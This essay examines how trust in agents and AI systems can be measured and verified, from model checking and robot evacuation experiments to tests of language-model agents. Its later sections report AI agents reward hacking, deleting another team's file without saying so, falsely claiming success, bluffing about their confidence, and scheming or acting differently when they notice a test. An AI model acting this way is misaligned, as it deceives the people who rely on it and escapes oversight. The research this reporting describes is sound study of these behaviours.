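The trust relations could come from ratings or past transactions. *Measuring Trust and Automatic Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) combines measuring trust with verifying it. The thesis *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions* proposes checking trust without access to the agents' internal specifications. The check happens when agents are about to interact, so it could use more recent data than a check made at the design stage.

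Bentahar and colleagues note that agents who join a system only briefly may not leave enough data to evaluate. Even an accurate score would be of little use in Mara's table, where only a match between values counts. Using the score would require a rule that turns evidence about Ines into the right pattern of matches, including for futures in which she fails.

Akintunde and colleagues also take willingness as given, but their claims about ability are better supported because their program derives ability from the available actions. A stored value gives no comparable reason to think that Ines can drive.

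## Arguments for and against checking trust before deployment

Akintunde and colleagues want a program to work out whom people can trust, so that they can find out before they hand over a task. The case for such a check rests on four premises:

1. People have good reason to rely on a system for a task if it can do the task and will do it.
2. Whether it can and will do the task depends on the states it may be in and on how it moves between them.
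3. A model checker can settle questions about states and transitions for every run of a model.
4. The model matches the system that people are going to use.

If all four are true, a check before deployment can establish whether people have good reason to rely on the system.

The main argument for checking trust before deployment is that the checker covers every possible run. Suppose a delivery vehicle gets stuck only when its battery is low, it is raining and the main road is closed. If each of these happens independently on one day in twenty, the vehicle fails on one day in 8,000. A company that tested it for 1,000 days would have an 88% chance of seeing no failure. But three yes-or-no facts have only eight combinations, so a checker would quickly find the one that causes the failure.

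A good record also goes out of date when conditions change, as it did for the vehicle whose battery had run down. Akintunde and colleagues add that judging agents by their record alone can bias the evaluation. They don't explain how, but a newcomer with no record could, for example, lose every job to a mediocre rival with a long one.

### People who followed a faulty robot

People may also fail to notice, or to care, that a machine is unreliable. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to test this, and reported the results in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They didn't know the purpose of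 the experiment, or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

The researchers then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

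In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had watched it lose its way minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller studies of different failures. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. According to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 of the 42 participants across all the studies followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 in the smaller studies followed it.

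The exit at the back was real, so following the robot there wasn't obviously foolish. A robot that can't find a conference room might still have correct information about where the fire is. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because most of the people the robot sent there didn't leave the way they had come in, though only a handful of people faced that choice.

Danger seems to affect whether people follow a robot that has made mistakes. In Robinette's earlier virtual experiments, they did not. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people whose safety depends on a robot may shift responsibility onto it. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner, who worked on the 2016 study, says that people in emergencies tend to react to a robot without considering its performance. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided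 evacuation* (2023) reports an experiment with 112 people, about 95% of whom followed a robot that offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit.

These results support checking robots in advance, because a check would have given the building's manager a reason to keep the robot out. Volunteers who ignored what they had just seen would probably have ignored a certificate displayed on the robot too.

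### Are ability and willingness enough?

Salehi Fathabadi gives the example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic system experts have verified for accuracy and fairness, but nobody wants to use it. The physicians distrust the system because they can't see how it reaches its diagnoses, and the administrators hesitate because they don't know who would be liable for a mistake. She argues that public trust depends on fairness, transparency, accountability and the chance to contest decisions, and that verification mostly leaves these out.

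The argument can be defended as a claim about when people have good reason to rely on a system, not when they actually do, but this defence fails when distrust changes the outcome. On this view, the contact-tracing apps that Herzig mentions deserved trust on privacy whether or not citizens gave it. In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, however, Salehi Fathabadi imagines an automatic train control system that provably never causes a collision under specified track conditions. Operators who don't understand its decisions override it by hand, and the railway becomes less safe. The proof covers only the automatic system, although passengers also rely on its operators.

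Values are easier to include, because a modeller can write them into the task. One of Salehi Fathabadi's formulas for a road junction gives pedestrian safety priority over traffic flow whenever pedestrians are present. Another requires a comprehensible explanation for every routing decision. A program can check that each decision has an explanation labelled "comprehensible", but finding out whether drivers understand the explanation requires asking them.

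Accountability affects how reliable a system needs to be. If the hospital gains 100 dollars from each correct diagnosis and loses 900 from each wrong one, it breaks even when the system is right 90% of the time. If the manufacturer agrees to cover two-thirds of the losses, the hospital breaks even at 75%, so a system that is right 80% of the time becomes worth using even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The manufacturer's promise would make no difference if a check could show that the system never fails, so accountability matters more when a check leaves more doubt.

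### Willingness and computing time

The premise about states and transitions is plausible for ability but doubtful for willingness, because a checker that looks up declared intentions, or attempts that the modeller has written in, only returns information that somebody supplied.

There is a good reply for machines that run a known program. Suppose the vehicle's program makes it drive whenever it has a parcel and a full battery, and wait otherwise. The modeller can build this program into the model and check whether the parcel arrives on every run, rather than whether the vehicle has some strategy for delivering it. Nobody then has to declare an intention. If the check fails, the counterexample shows whether the vehicle stood still with a full battery or set off and broke down, so the user still learns what to fix.

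This doesn't work for Ines, who has no program that anyone can read, and trained AI systems raise a similar problem. Akintunde and colleagues say their approach is compatible with designs in which a neural network handles perception and a separate, readable controller makes the decisions. A checker could tell from the controller whether a vehicle built this way will brake for a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether the network will detect her.

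The objection to the premise about model checkers is that the most expressive logics are too hard to check. No program can decide every formula of PRTL*, and checking what agents can achieve without full information is often slow. This seems the least serious of the objections, because a modeller needs an answer only for her own case and can often check an easier property instead. Whoever issues the certificate should then state which property was checked. Otherwise, a customer who sees only the word "verified" may assume that the vehicle always delivers, when the check showed only that it can deliver within three steps, which is a much weaker assurance.

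### After deployment

A model that matches the vehicle when first checked may no longer match it after a software update and the introduction of a one-way system. One reply is to repeat the check, for example whenever the battery level changes, but this helps only with changes that the model can represent. If the model has no variable for roadworks, they will not affect the checker's answer.

Salehi Fathabadi suggests combining formal verification of a system's general properties with statistical tests and runtime monitoring of its learned parts. A monitor could also compare each delivery with the model and suspend the vehicle's certificate as soon as the vehicle does something the model rules out. After 300 deliveries without a mismatch, the company could be 95% confident that mismatches affect fewer than one delivery in a hundred, if conditions stay the same.

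That proviso reintroduces the familiar weakness of past records, because the best evidence that a model matches a real system is how well it has predicted the system's behaviour so far. A defender of checking therefore still needs records, but uses them as evidence for the model rather than as direct evidence about the next delivery.

Matching each agent separately may not be enough either. Salehi Fathabadi points out that AI assistants might each behave correctly yet produce a biased pattern across a diverse population of users. A checker could detect this only in a model of all of them together, which would be far larger.

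### Salehi Fathabadi's critique

Salehi Fathabadi was more hopeful in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, published a year before her 2026 critique. There she proposed proving that robots behave in ways that justify trust, and sketched a definition of a trustworthy action as one that is explainable, predictable and safe. A robot that does nothing would meet this definition, so it also needs to require that the robot complete its task. In 2026 she still regarded verification as essential, but argued that current methods are fundamentally inadequate for earning public trust.

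One of her complaints is that these methods treat trust as a fixed property, whereas people's trust grows with success, falls after failure and sometimes recovers. She argues that a method that assumes fixed trust in effect verifies that trust cannot adapt, and cites the work of Drawel and colleagues as an example. This is a little unfair, since in their models a truster's stored values can change from one state to the next. The complaint also matters less when a program checks trustworthiness rather than trust, because a proof that a system can do its job still holds when people's trust in it changes. But she is right that a snapshot of people's trust is little help in predicting how they will respond to the system's first failure.

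She therefore sketches Trust Evolution Temporal Logic, or TETL, for stating how trust should change. Its central formula, slightly simplified, is:

G(E(i, e) → F A(i, e, c))

Here E(i, e) means that user i takes in evidence e about the system, and A(i, e, c) means that i's trust adapts to this evidence in a way that meets criteria c. As before, G means "always from now on" and F means "sooner or later". So whenever users take in evidence, their trust must eventually adapt to it in a way that meets the criteria. In Salehi Fathabadi's road junction example, the users are vehicles, the evidence is how well the traffic signals have been working, and the criteria are fairness and reliability.

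The formula is easy to satisfy. "Sooner or later" sets no deadline, so an evacuee who follows a faulty robot into a dark room and reconsiders only the next day satisfies it. Someone who never takes in the evidence also satisfies it, trivially. Whether a change of trust is appropriate depends entirely on the criteria, which the formula doesn't define.

A more useful requirement might be that a vehicle's trust in a signal falls by at least 0.2 before the next junction whenever the signal fails, and rises again after ten correct signals in a row. A program could check this for vehicles, because engineers write the rule vehicles use to update their trust. Nobody writes that rule for people, so checking their trust would require a psychological model. A model for evacuations would naturally have been based on Robinette's virtual experiments, and would have wrongly predicted that people abandon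 a faulty robot.

She next criticises what she calls "certification theatre", in which a system meets every formal requirement and gets its certificate while the people it affects still can't understand it, control it or hold anyone to account. This needn't be a disaster, since people can sensibly rely on lifts and medicines without reading the test reports because inspectors read them. But *The Trust-Safety Divide* lists regulatory inspectors among those who struggle with the output of proof tools, and if they can't understand it, the public is relying on the manufacturer's word.

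In an Event-B model of delivery vehicles that Salehi Fathabadi helped to write, the guarantee that only trusted vehicles start tasks holds because no vehicle ever starts one. A customer told only that a computer had proved the guarantee would be badly misled. It would help to tell people, as Salehi Fathabadi recommends, what the proof establishes, under what assumptions and with what confidence.

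She also argues that verification leaves responsibility unassigned. If every component meets its specification and harm still occurs, the fault might lie with the training data, the design, the setting or the human operators, and a proof of correctness doesn't show which. She proposes a function that gives each agent a share of responsibility for each outcome, with the shares for each outcome adding up to 1.

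She doesn't explain how to calculate the shares, and they can leave out what an engineer most needs to know. Suppose two identical vans block a junction. Each gets a share of 1/2 whether one van would have been enough to block it or it took both, but removing one van clears the junction only if it took both. The hospital's administrators also can't use the shares to work out who pays for a wrong diagnosis, because that depends on the law.

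Her overall proposal, "participatory verification", would have the people affected by a system help choose the requirements, question the assumptions and interpret the results. She acknowledges that a workshop can include only a few of them, while a deployed system may have millions of users with conflicting values. Nobody has implemented the junction example, and existing tools would need extending to handle TETL.

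### Does verified trust still count as trust?

A more philosophical objection is that people who have verified that a system will do a task no longer need to trust it. Herzig, following Castelfranchi and Falcone, describes trust as believing without knowing, so a successful check would end trust in his sense. Akintunde and colleagues head their definition "I trust Γ if I know they can deliver", which means that a successful check makes trust possible.

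The formulas differ less than the slogans do. Herzig's formula requires Mara to believe that Ines is able and willing, but it doesn't require her to have any doubt. It is still true if Mara knows these things, because she then also believes them. To make the formula match his description, Herzig would have to add the condition that she doesn't know them. Mara would then stop trusting Ines exactly when she had the best possible reason to rely on her. This sounds odd, but it matches how people talk, since they wouldn't say that a shopkeeper who counts the notes before handing over the goods is trusting the customer about the amount.

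The argument for checking holds whether or not trust excludes knowledge, because its conclusion is about reliance. If trust does exclude knowledge, the argument implies that people can sometimes manage without trust, which a hospital would be glad to do. The objection would be stronger if checking destroyed something valuable. It may do so between friends, since Ines would probably be hurt if Mara tracked her phone at five in the morning. With a delivery vehicle, the main loss is the time and money spent on checking.

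### Trust as checking less often

Some game theorists define trusting someone as checking less often what they do. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models trust as a shortcut that people use to simplify their dealings with others. Perret, Han and colleagues extended the idea to a wider range of games in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), and presented it to researchers on human-AI interaction in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction* in July 2026. Castelfranchi and Falcone also contrast "strict" trust with monitoring, but Perret and colleagues use the amount of checking as the measure of trust. An experimenter can then measure trust without access to anyone's state of mind, which is useful with people and with AI systems built on language models.

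In their model, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point in a round where both cooperate and nothing where both defect. If only one defects, the defector can get up to 2 points and the cooperator can lose up to 1. A player who wants to know what the other did has to pay for a check. Two of the strategies are especially relevant:

- A *trusting cooperator* starts by cooperating, then copies its partner's last move, and checks every round. Once it has seen enough cooperation, it keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If it catches a defection, it goes back to copying and checking for the rest of the game.
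- An *exploiter* cooperates until its partner begins to trust it, and then always defects.

The table applies their payoff formulas to a game of 50 rounds in which trust begins after three rounds, each check lowers the payoff by 0.25, and the temptation to defect is as large as the model allows. A partner who always cooperated and never checked would get 50 points.

| Chance of a check in each round after trust begins | Cost of checking an honest partner | Rounds in which the exploiter takes advantage | Exploiter's total |
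|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 4 | 10.25 |
| 0.04 | 1.2 | 21 | 45 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 47 | 96 |

The last row is the only one in which a partner gains more from exploitation than from honest cooperation. The truster can therefore skip most checks without giving a partner a reason to cheat, as long as she checks more than about one round in thirty.

Perret and colleagues also modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy successful strategies. When the temptation to defect was strong and checking costs were intermediate, trusting cooperation did better than any other strategy, and its availability made cooperation more common. Trusting cooperators also cope well with accidental defections, because they often don't notice them and keep cooperating. A single accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations between two players who copy each other's every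 move.

If trust is reduced checking, then a check before deployment comes before trust rather than replacing it, because trust begins when people stop checking. A company that tests a system and never monitors it afterwards matches the last row of the table. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to a "scheming" AI system, which seems to share its developers' goals during training but pursues others once they are no longer watching closely. A model checker has an advantage over ordinary tests here because it covers every run of the model, so it will find a defection in round four if the model includes one.

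The account leaves out why a partner defects. An accident and a betrayal look the same to the truster, so she can't tell incompetence from unwillingness. Someone who stops checking because she is too busy also looks the same as someone who trusts.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI users and developers. In its numerical example, a developer earns 4 points a round from each user. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5, while the fine for an unsafe system is only 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer makes 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. If users check and leave after one bad round, the unsafe developer's average over ten rounds drops to 0.39. Assuming everyone starts out using the system, an unsafe developer therefore earns more than a safe one only when more than about 89% of users never check, so a minority of users who check can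 protect the rest.

That minority lasts only while the cost of checking is low. In the simulations, all developers became safe when checking cost little. When it cost a quarter of the benefit of a safe system, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and users eventually abandoned the systems. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires low-cost checking and penalties greater than the cost of safety. A certificate can lower the cost of checking, but only for people who can understand it.

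### Where the trust goes

Defenders of verification can also reply that it moves trust from the system to the model, the specification and the tool, rather than abolishing it. Experience with verified software supports them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems whose designers had proved them correct and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

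*Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post by Faria (2017), quotes a study of three such systems that found bugs in the specifications, in supporting tools and in the "shim", the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the rest of the computer. More than eight months of searching turned up none in the verified protocols themselves. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, adds that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. The designers of Verdi, one of the three systems, had been open about what their proofs left out. Slides from the University of Washington list the shim, the proof assistant, the programming language and the operating system as things users still have to trust.

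A 2026 test had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on a data-compression program verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. According to a summary at jmason.ie (2026) under the same title, the verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs. The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover, including one in the software that Lean programs need to run.

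The checker can also be wrong, although this is rarer. In July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof. A second, independent checker also accepted the disproof. A programmer traced the bug within three days.

Verification shifts trust from the agent itself to the proof tool, the model and the specification, which is usually an improvement. Thousands of people use the same proof tool and may find faults in it, but far fewer will examine the model of one company's delivery vehicle. Suppose a customer assigns a probability of 0.95 that the model matches the vehicle, 0.95 that the specification matches what she wants, and 0.999 that the tool works. If these are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.90. A perfect model would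 raise that to 0.95, while a perfect tool would barely change it.

Moving trust from the vehicle to the proof tool and the model can also change what the customer has to judge. A proof tool has no intentions, so unless someone has tampered with it, she only has to judge whether it is competent. The model often comes from the company that sells the vehicle, which may prefer to leave out the rainy day when the battery is low and the main road is closed. A customer who accepts the certificate therefore has to judge whether the company is willing to tell her when the vehicle won't deliver her parcel, rather than whether the vehicle is willing to deliver it.

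## Testing willingness in AI systems that are trained, not specified

A company that sells a delivery vehicle with a readable controller can show a customer the rule that determines whether the vehicle drives or waits, but the developer of a language model has no such rule. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody writes down what the model intends. An agent built on the model, which may run programs, edit files or send email, therefore has no list of intentions for a model checker to look up.

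The distinction between ability and willingness still applies. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend applying it to language-model agents and basing statements of confidence on evidence from specific tasks. Both ability and willingness then have to be tested by experiment, and willingness is much harder to test.

### What can be proved about a neural network

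In 2020 Michael Akintunde, who later worked on actual trust, and Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio introduced neural interpreted systems. Each agent perceives its surroundings through a neural network but chooses its actions by written rules. A program can check whether a group of these agents has a strategy that guarantees a given result within a fixed number of steps.

The check is exact because the networks consist of simple units. A typical unit takes a number x and outputs y = max(0, x), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Four inequalities express this, where d is either 0 or 1 and M is larger than x can ever be in size:

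y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ M·d, y ≤ x + M·(1 − d)

If d is 1, the inequalities force y to equal x, and if d is 0, they force y to be 0. The network becomes a list of such inequalities, and a solver searches for an input that breaks the required property. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input, including untested ones. But each unit adds a yes-or-no variable, so 100 units allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Solvers can skip most of them, which makes the method practical for small networks.

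In a language-model agent, the network is vastly larger, and it makes the decisions as well as reading the input. A faster solver might help with the size, but someone would still have to write down the property to be verified. "The two aircraft stay 100 feet apart" can be written as an inequality, but nobody knows how to do that for "the agent does what the user meant".

Engineers can still specify the agent's actions. In AgentSpec, a rule language that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun proposed in 2025, each rule consists of an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and a response such as stopping the action or asking the user. For example, a rule might stop an agent from deleting any file that another team has opened this week. If every deletion is checked against the rule, the agent will not delete such a file.

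That guarantee is real, but it works by taking away an ability, and the agent may be as inclined to delete the file as before. Mirsky and colleagues also warn that guarantees proved for a model can fail when tools have unexpected effects, as when a "tidy up" command deletes files without triggering the rule. Enforcing the rule also doesn't test whether the agent can do its job, so developers still rely on benchmarks for that.

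### Passing, failing and cheating

An agent that correctly repairs twenty different programs is evidently able to repair programs of that kind. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may not know how to do the repair, or may know how and not do it. Developers train agents to do well on ordinary tasks, so inability is usually the better guess. That guess is less reliable when the test concerns a dangerous skill, which the agent may decline to use or have some reason to hide.

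Passing a test isn't always evidence of ability either. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that solved test problems using information they wouldn't have had in a realistic setting. An agent that passes this way can find an answer but may not be able to work one out. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring flaws that let agents score well on benchmarks without doing the task.

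Testers can give an agent a task they know it can't do honestly, and see what it does instead. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a sorting task with an adjustable time limit. With a limit of 0.1 milliseconds, no Python program can sort fast enough, so an agent that passes must have cheated.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* comes closest to measuring ability and willingness separately. The researchers trained several open models on 371 examples of ways to exploit coding tests, then tested them on 13 new types of exploit. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

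The two models were about equally able to cheat, so the difference is in their willingness. Dividing the second rate by the first, as with disposition trust and competence trust in PRTL*, gives roughly 0.7 for GPT-OSS and less than 0.15 for Qwen. This assumes both models tried their best when asked. If one held back, its ability to cheat is higher than 35%.

A smaller model, Qwen 3 4B, caused the opposite confusion, in which incompetence looked like cheating. It tended to write honest code that failed on unusual inputs. When the tests didn't cover those inputs, the code passed, and the researchers' measure counted it as an exploit.

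### How often agents cheat

The widest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times.

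Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The rates below come from Gray Swan and from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

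| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These scores depend on competence as well as willingness, because an agent has to find a shortcut before it can take one. A model too weak to find any would score 0%. Weakness is an unlikely explanation for the score of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, but it could make a small model seem less willing to take shortcuts than it is.

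High rates are ambiguous too. The agent that deleted the file may not have understood that the other team needed it, which would be a failure of competence. Misunderstanding can't explain some other cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. The institute, AISI, used another language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cheating.

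An average can also hide where the cheating happens. An agent would score 0.8% if it cheated 0.8% of the time in all 25 scenarios, or if it cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user whose work resembles that one scenario should expect the agent to cheat one time in five.

Gray Swan's target is a cheating rate very close to zero. Its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, points out that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent has 50 opportunities in a day, a 0.8% rate gives it about a one-in-three chance of cheating at least once, and at 62.8% it would cheat about 31 times.

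### What a thousand clean runs establish

Now suppose an agent does nothing wrong in 1,000 test runs. If it misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If an agent behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate it would misbehave about 300 times in 100,000 tasks. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. To lower it to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

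The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs are 40 repeats of 25 scenarios, and an agent that behaves well once in a scenario always behaves well in that scenario. Then the tester has only 25 independent observations, and the agent could still misbehave in up to 11% of new scenarios.

The calculation applies only to runs like those in the test, and small differences can greatly change how agents behave. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. Vaid gave teams of coding agents a defective automated test and told them not to bypass it, though they could report the problem. Of the agents that saw a colleague's shortcut accepted, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

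A tester who used only legitimate examples would therefore estimate a rate of 4%. If one agent in ten encountered an accepted shortcut after deployment, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 94% = 13%. Models differed a lot. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted shortcut in 84 trials and spotted the faulty test every time. By the same calculation, that record is consistent with missing the defect up to 3.5% of the time.

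Agents may also notice that they are in a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. It may well behave just as honestly in ordinary use. But a model that behaved honestly only when it noticed a test would pass every test it recognized, however many it was given, so the low rate is weaker evidence of honesty than it would be for a model that couldn't tell it was being tested.

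Records of real use largely avoid this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. It was unable to do part of the job and unwilling to admit it. But this evidence becomes available only after people have started relying on the agent.

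A proof that covers every run of a model leaves no remaining 0.3%, but it applies to the model, whereas a test uses the agent itself. Engineers can model a language-model agent's tools and the written rules around it, but they have no model of what the agent will choose to do.

### An agent that is paid to sound confident

A user who can't inspect an agent might ask it how likely it is to succeed. The answer depends on both competence and willingness, since the agent has to know its chances and be willing to state them. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse a user who is unsure of both the agent's ability and its honesty.

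The user can do each task herself, at a cost in effort e, or pay the agent a smaller fee c. Success is worth r. If the agent's chance of success is ρ, delegating is worth rρ − c on average, and doing the task herself is worth r − e. So she should delegate when:

ρ > 1 − (e − c)/r

Suppose a task is worth 10 to a user, doing it herself would take effort she values at 4, and an agent charges 1 to do it. Delegating is better for her only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.7. The agent knows whether its chance is high or low, and it can report either. It gets the fee even if it fails, and the user finds out how well it does only by delegating.

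In an example with invented numbers, an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on tasks that are easy for it and 0.15 on hard ones. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one 40%. Honest agents report truthfully, and dishonest ones always report high confidence. The user starts with a probability of 0.5 that the agent is able and 0.5 that it is honest, and updates by Bayes' rule.

| What the user observes | Probability that the agent is honest | Probability that it is able |
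|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| low confidence | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| high confidence, then success | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| high confidence, then failure | 0.13 | 0.36 |

An agent that admits a task is too hard proves its honesty but damages its reputation for ability. If it claims high confidence and succeeds, the user raises her estimate of its ability but lowers her estimate of its honesty, because dishonest agents are more likely to make that claim. If it fails, she lowers both estimates, because she can't tell whether an honest agent was unlucky or a dishonest one overstated its confidence.

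Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so an agent would lose nothing by bluffing. If a failure would instead lose the agent its next job, its choice depends on the weight δ it puts on the current fee, with 1 − δ on the next one. By bluffing, the agent gains δc, but it loses (1 − δ)c if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − ρ. It therefore always bluffs if δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − ρ. When ρ is 0.15, it always bluffs if δ is above about 0.46, and sometimes bluffs if δ is lower.

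The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. They tested 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of δ. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less than would have been profitable, mainly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

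The experiment separates willingness from competence. The model knew its odds, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the false reports. However, the experiment measures willingness to report honestly, which is narrower than willingness to do the task. The model was also playing an agent whose income depends on being hired, so part of the 56% may reflect how well it plays an assigned role.

Nobody told the model its odds of answering real multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly, so Arghal and colleagues compared the confidence it reported inside and outside the game. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.096 above its accuracy, which is a failure of self-knowledge. The game's incentives doubled this gap to 0.192. When the model reported confidence of 0.9 or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time in it.

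By their calculation, a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how often the model bluffs would let her recover only 29% of this loss, because the reports no longer tell her which tasks are hard. Greater ability makes up for some of the dishonesty. If every agent is dishonest, a trusting user would be better off with no agent unless at least about 64% of agents are able. Even when all of them are able, she still loses 36% of the potential gain.

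### When agents stop checking one another

Language-model agents increasingly act as trusters too, because they work in teams. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measures an agent's trust by how much less it spends on checking a teammate, which is similar to the approach of Perret and colleagues.

Four agents must give a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle. For the other three, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check one puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random, so repeated checking is also dangerous. The same language model plays three of the agents, and a script controls the fourth, including when it is wrong.

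Some models check more than others, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
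| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable team about 60% to 85% less. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and almost all its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. Chen concludes that after an early failure, models keep checking much more than they do with a reliable partner, but Sonnet checked almost the same amount in both cases. The samples are small, with five sequences of games for each model with a reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

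Models also differed in whom they checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% before the failure, while Opus and Sonnet kept checking the whole team. Two failures aroused more suspicion when they came close together. Sonnet then aimed 57% of its checks at the failing partner, compared with 24% when the failures were far apart.

Chen's experiment doesn't separate the partner's competence from its willingness. Chen says the measure is separable from competence, but this refers to the checking agent's own skill at the puzzles. The partner's mistakes are scripted, and the other agents can't tell from what they see whether it is bad at puzzles or trying to get them killed. A follow-up could compare a partner that fails only on hard puzzles with one that fails only when it gains from the others' deaths. A sensible truster would check the first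 partner's work on hard puzzles and stop working with the second.

### Arguing from inability or from good disposition

Developers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen set out several kinds of argument for one. An *inability* argument holds that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A *trustworthiness* argument holds that it wouldn't, even though it could. (They use the word for disposition alone, not for ability and willingness together.)

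Mara can trust Ines to drive her only if Ines is able *and* willing to. But Mara is safe from a harm if the agent is unable *or* unwilling to cause it, so a sound argument for either is enough.

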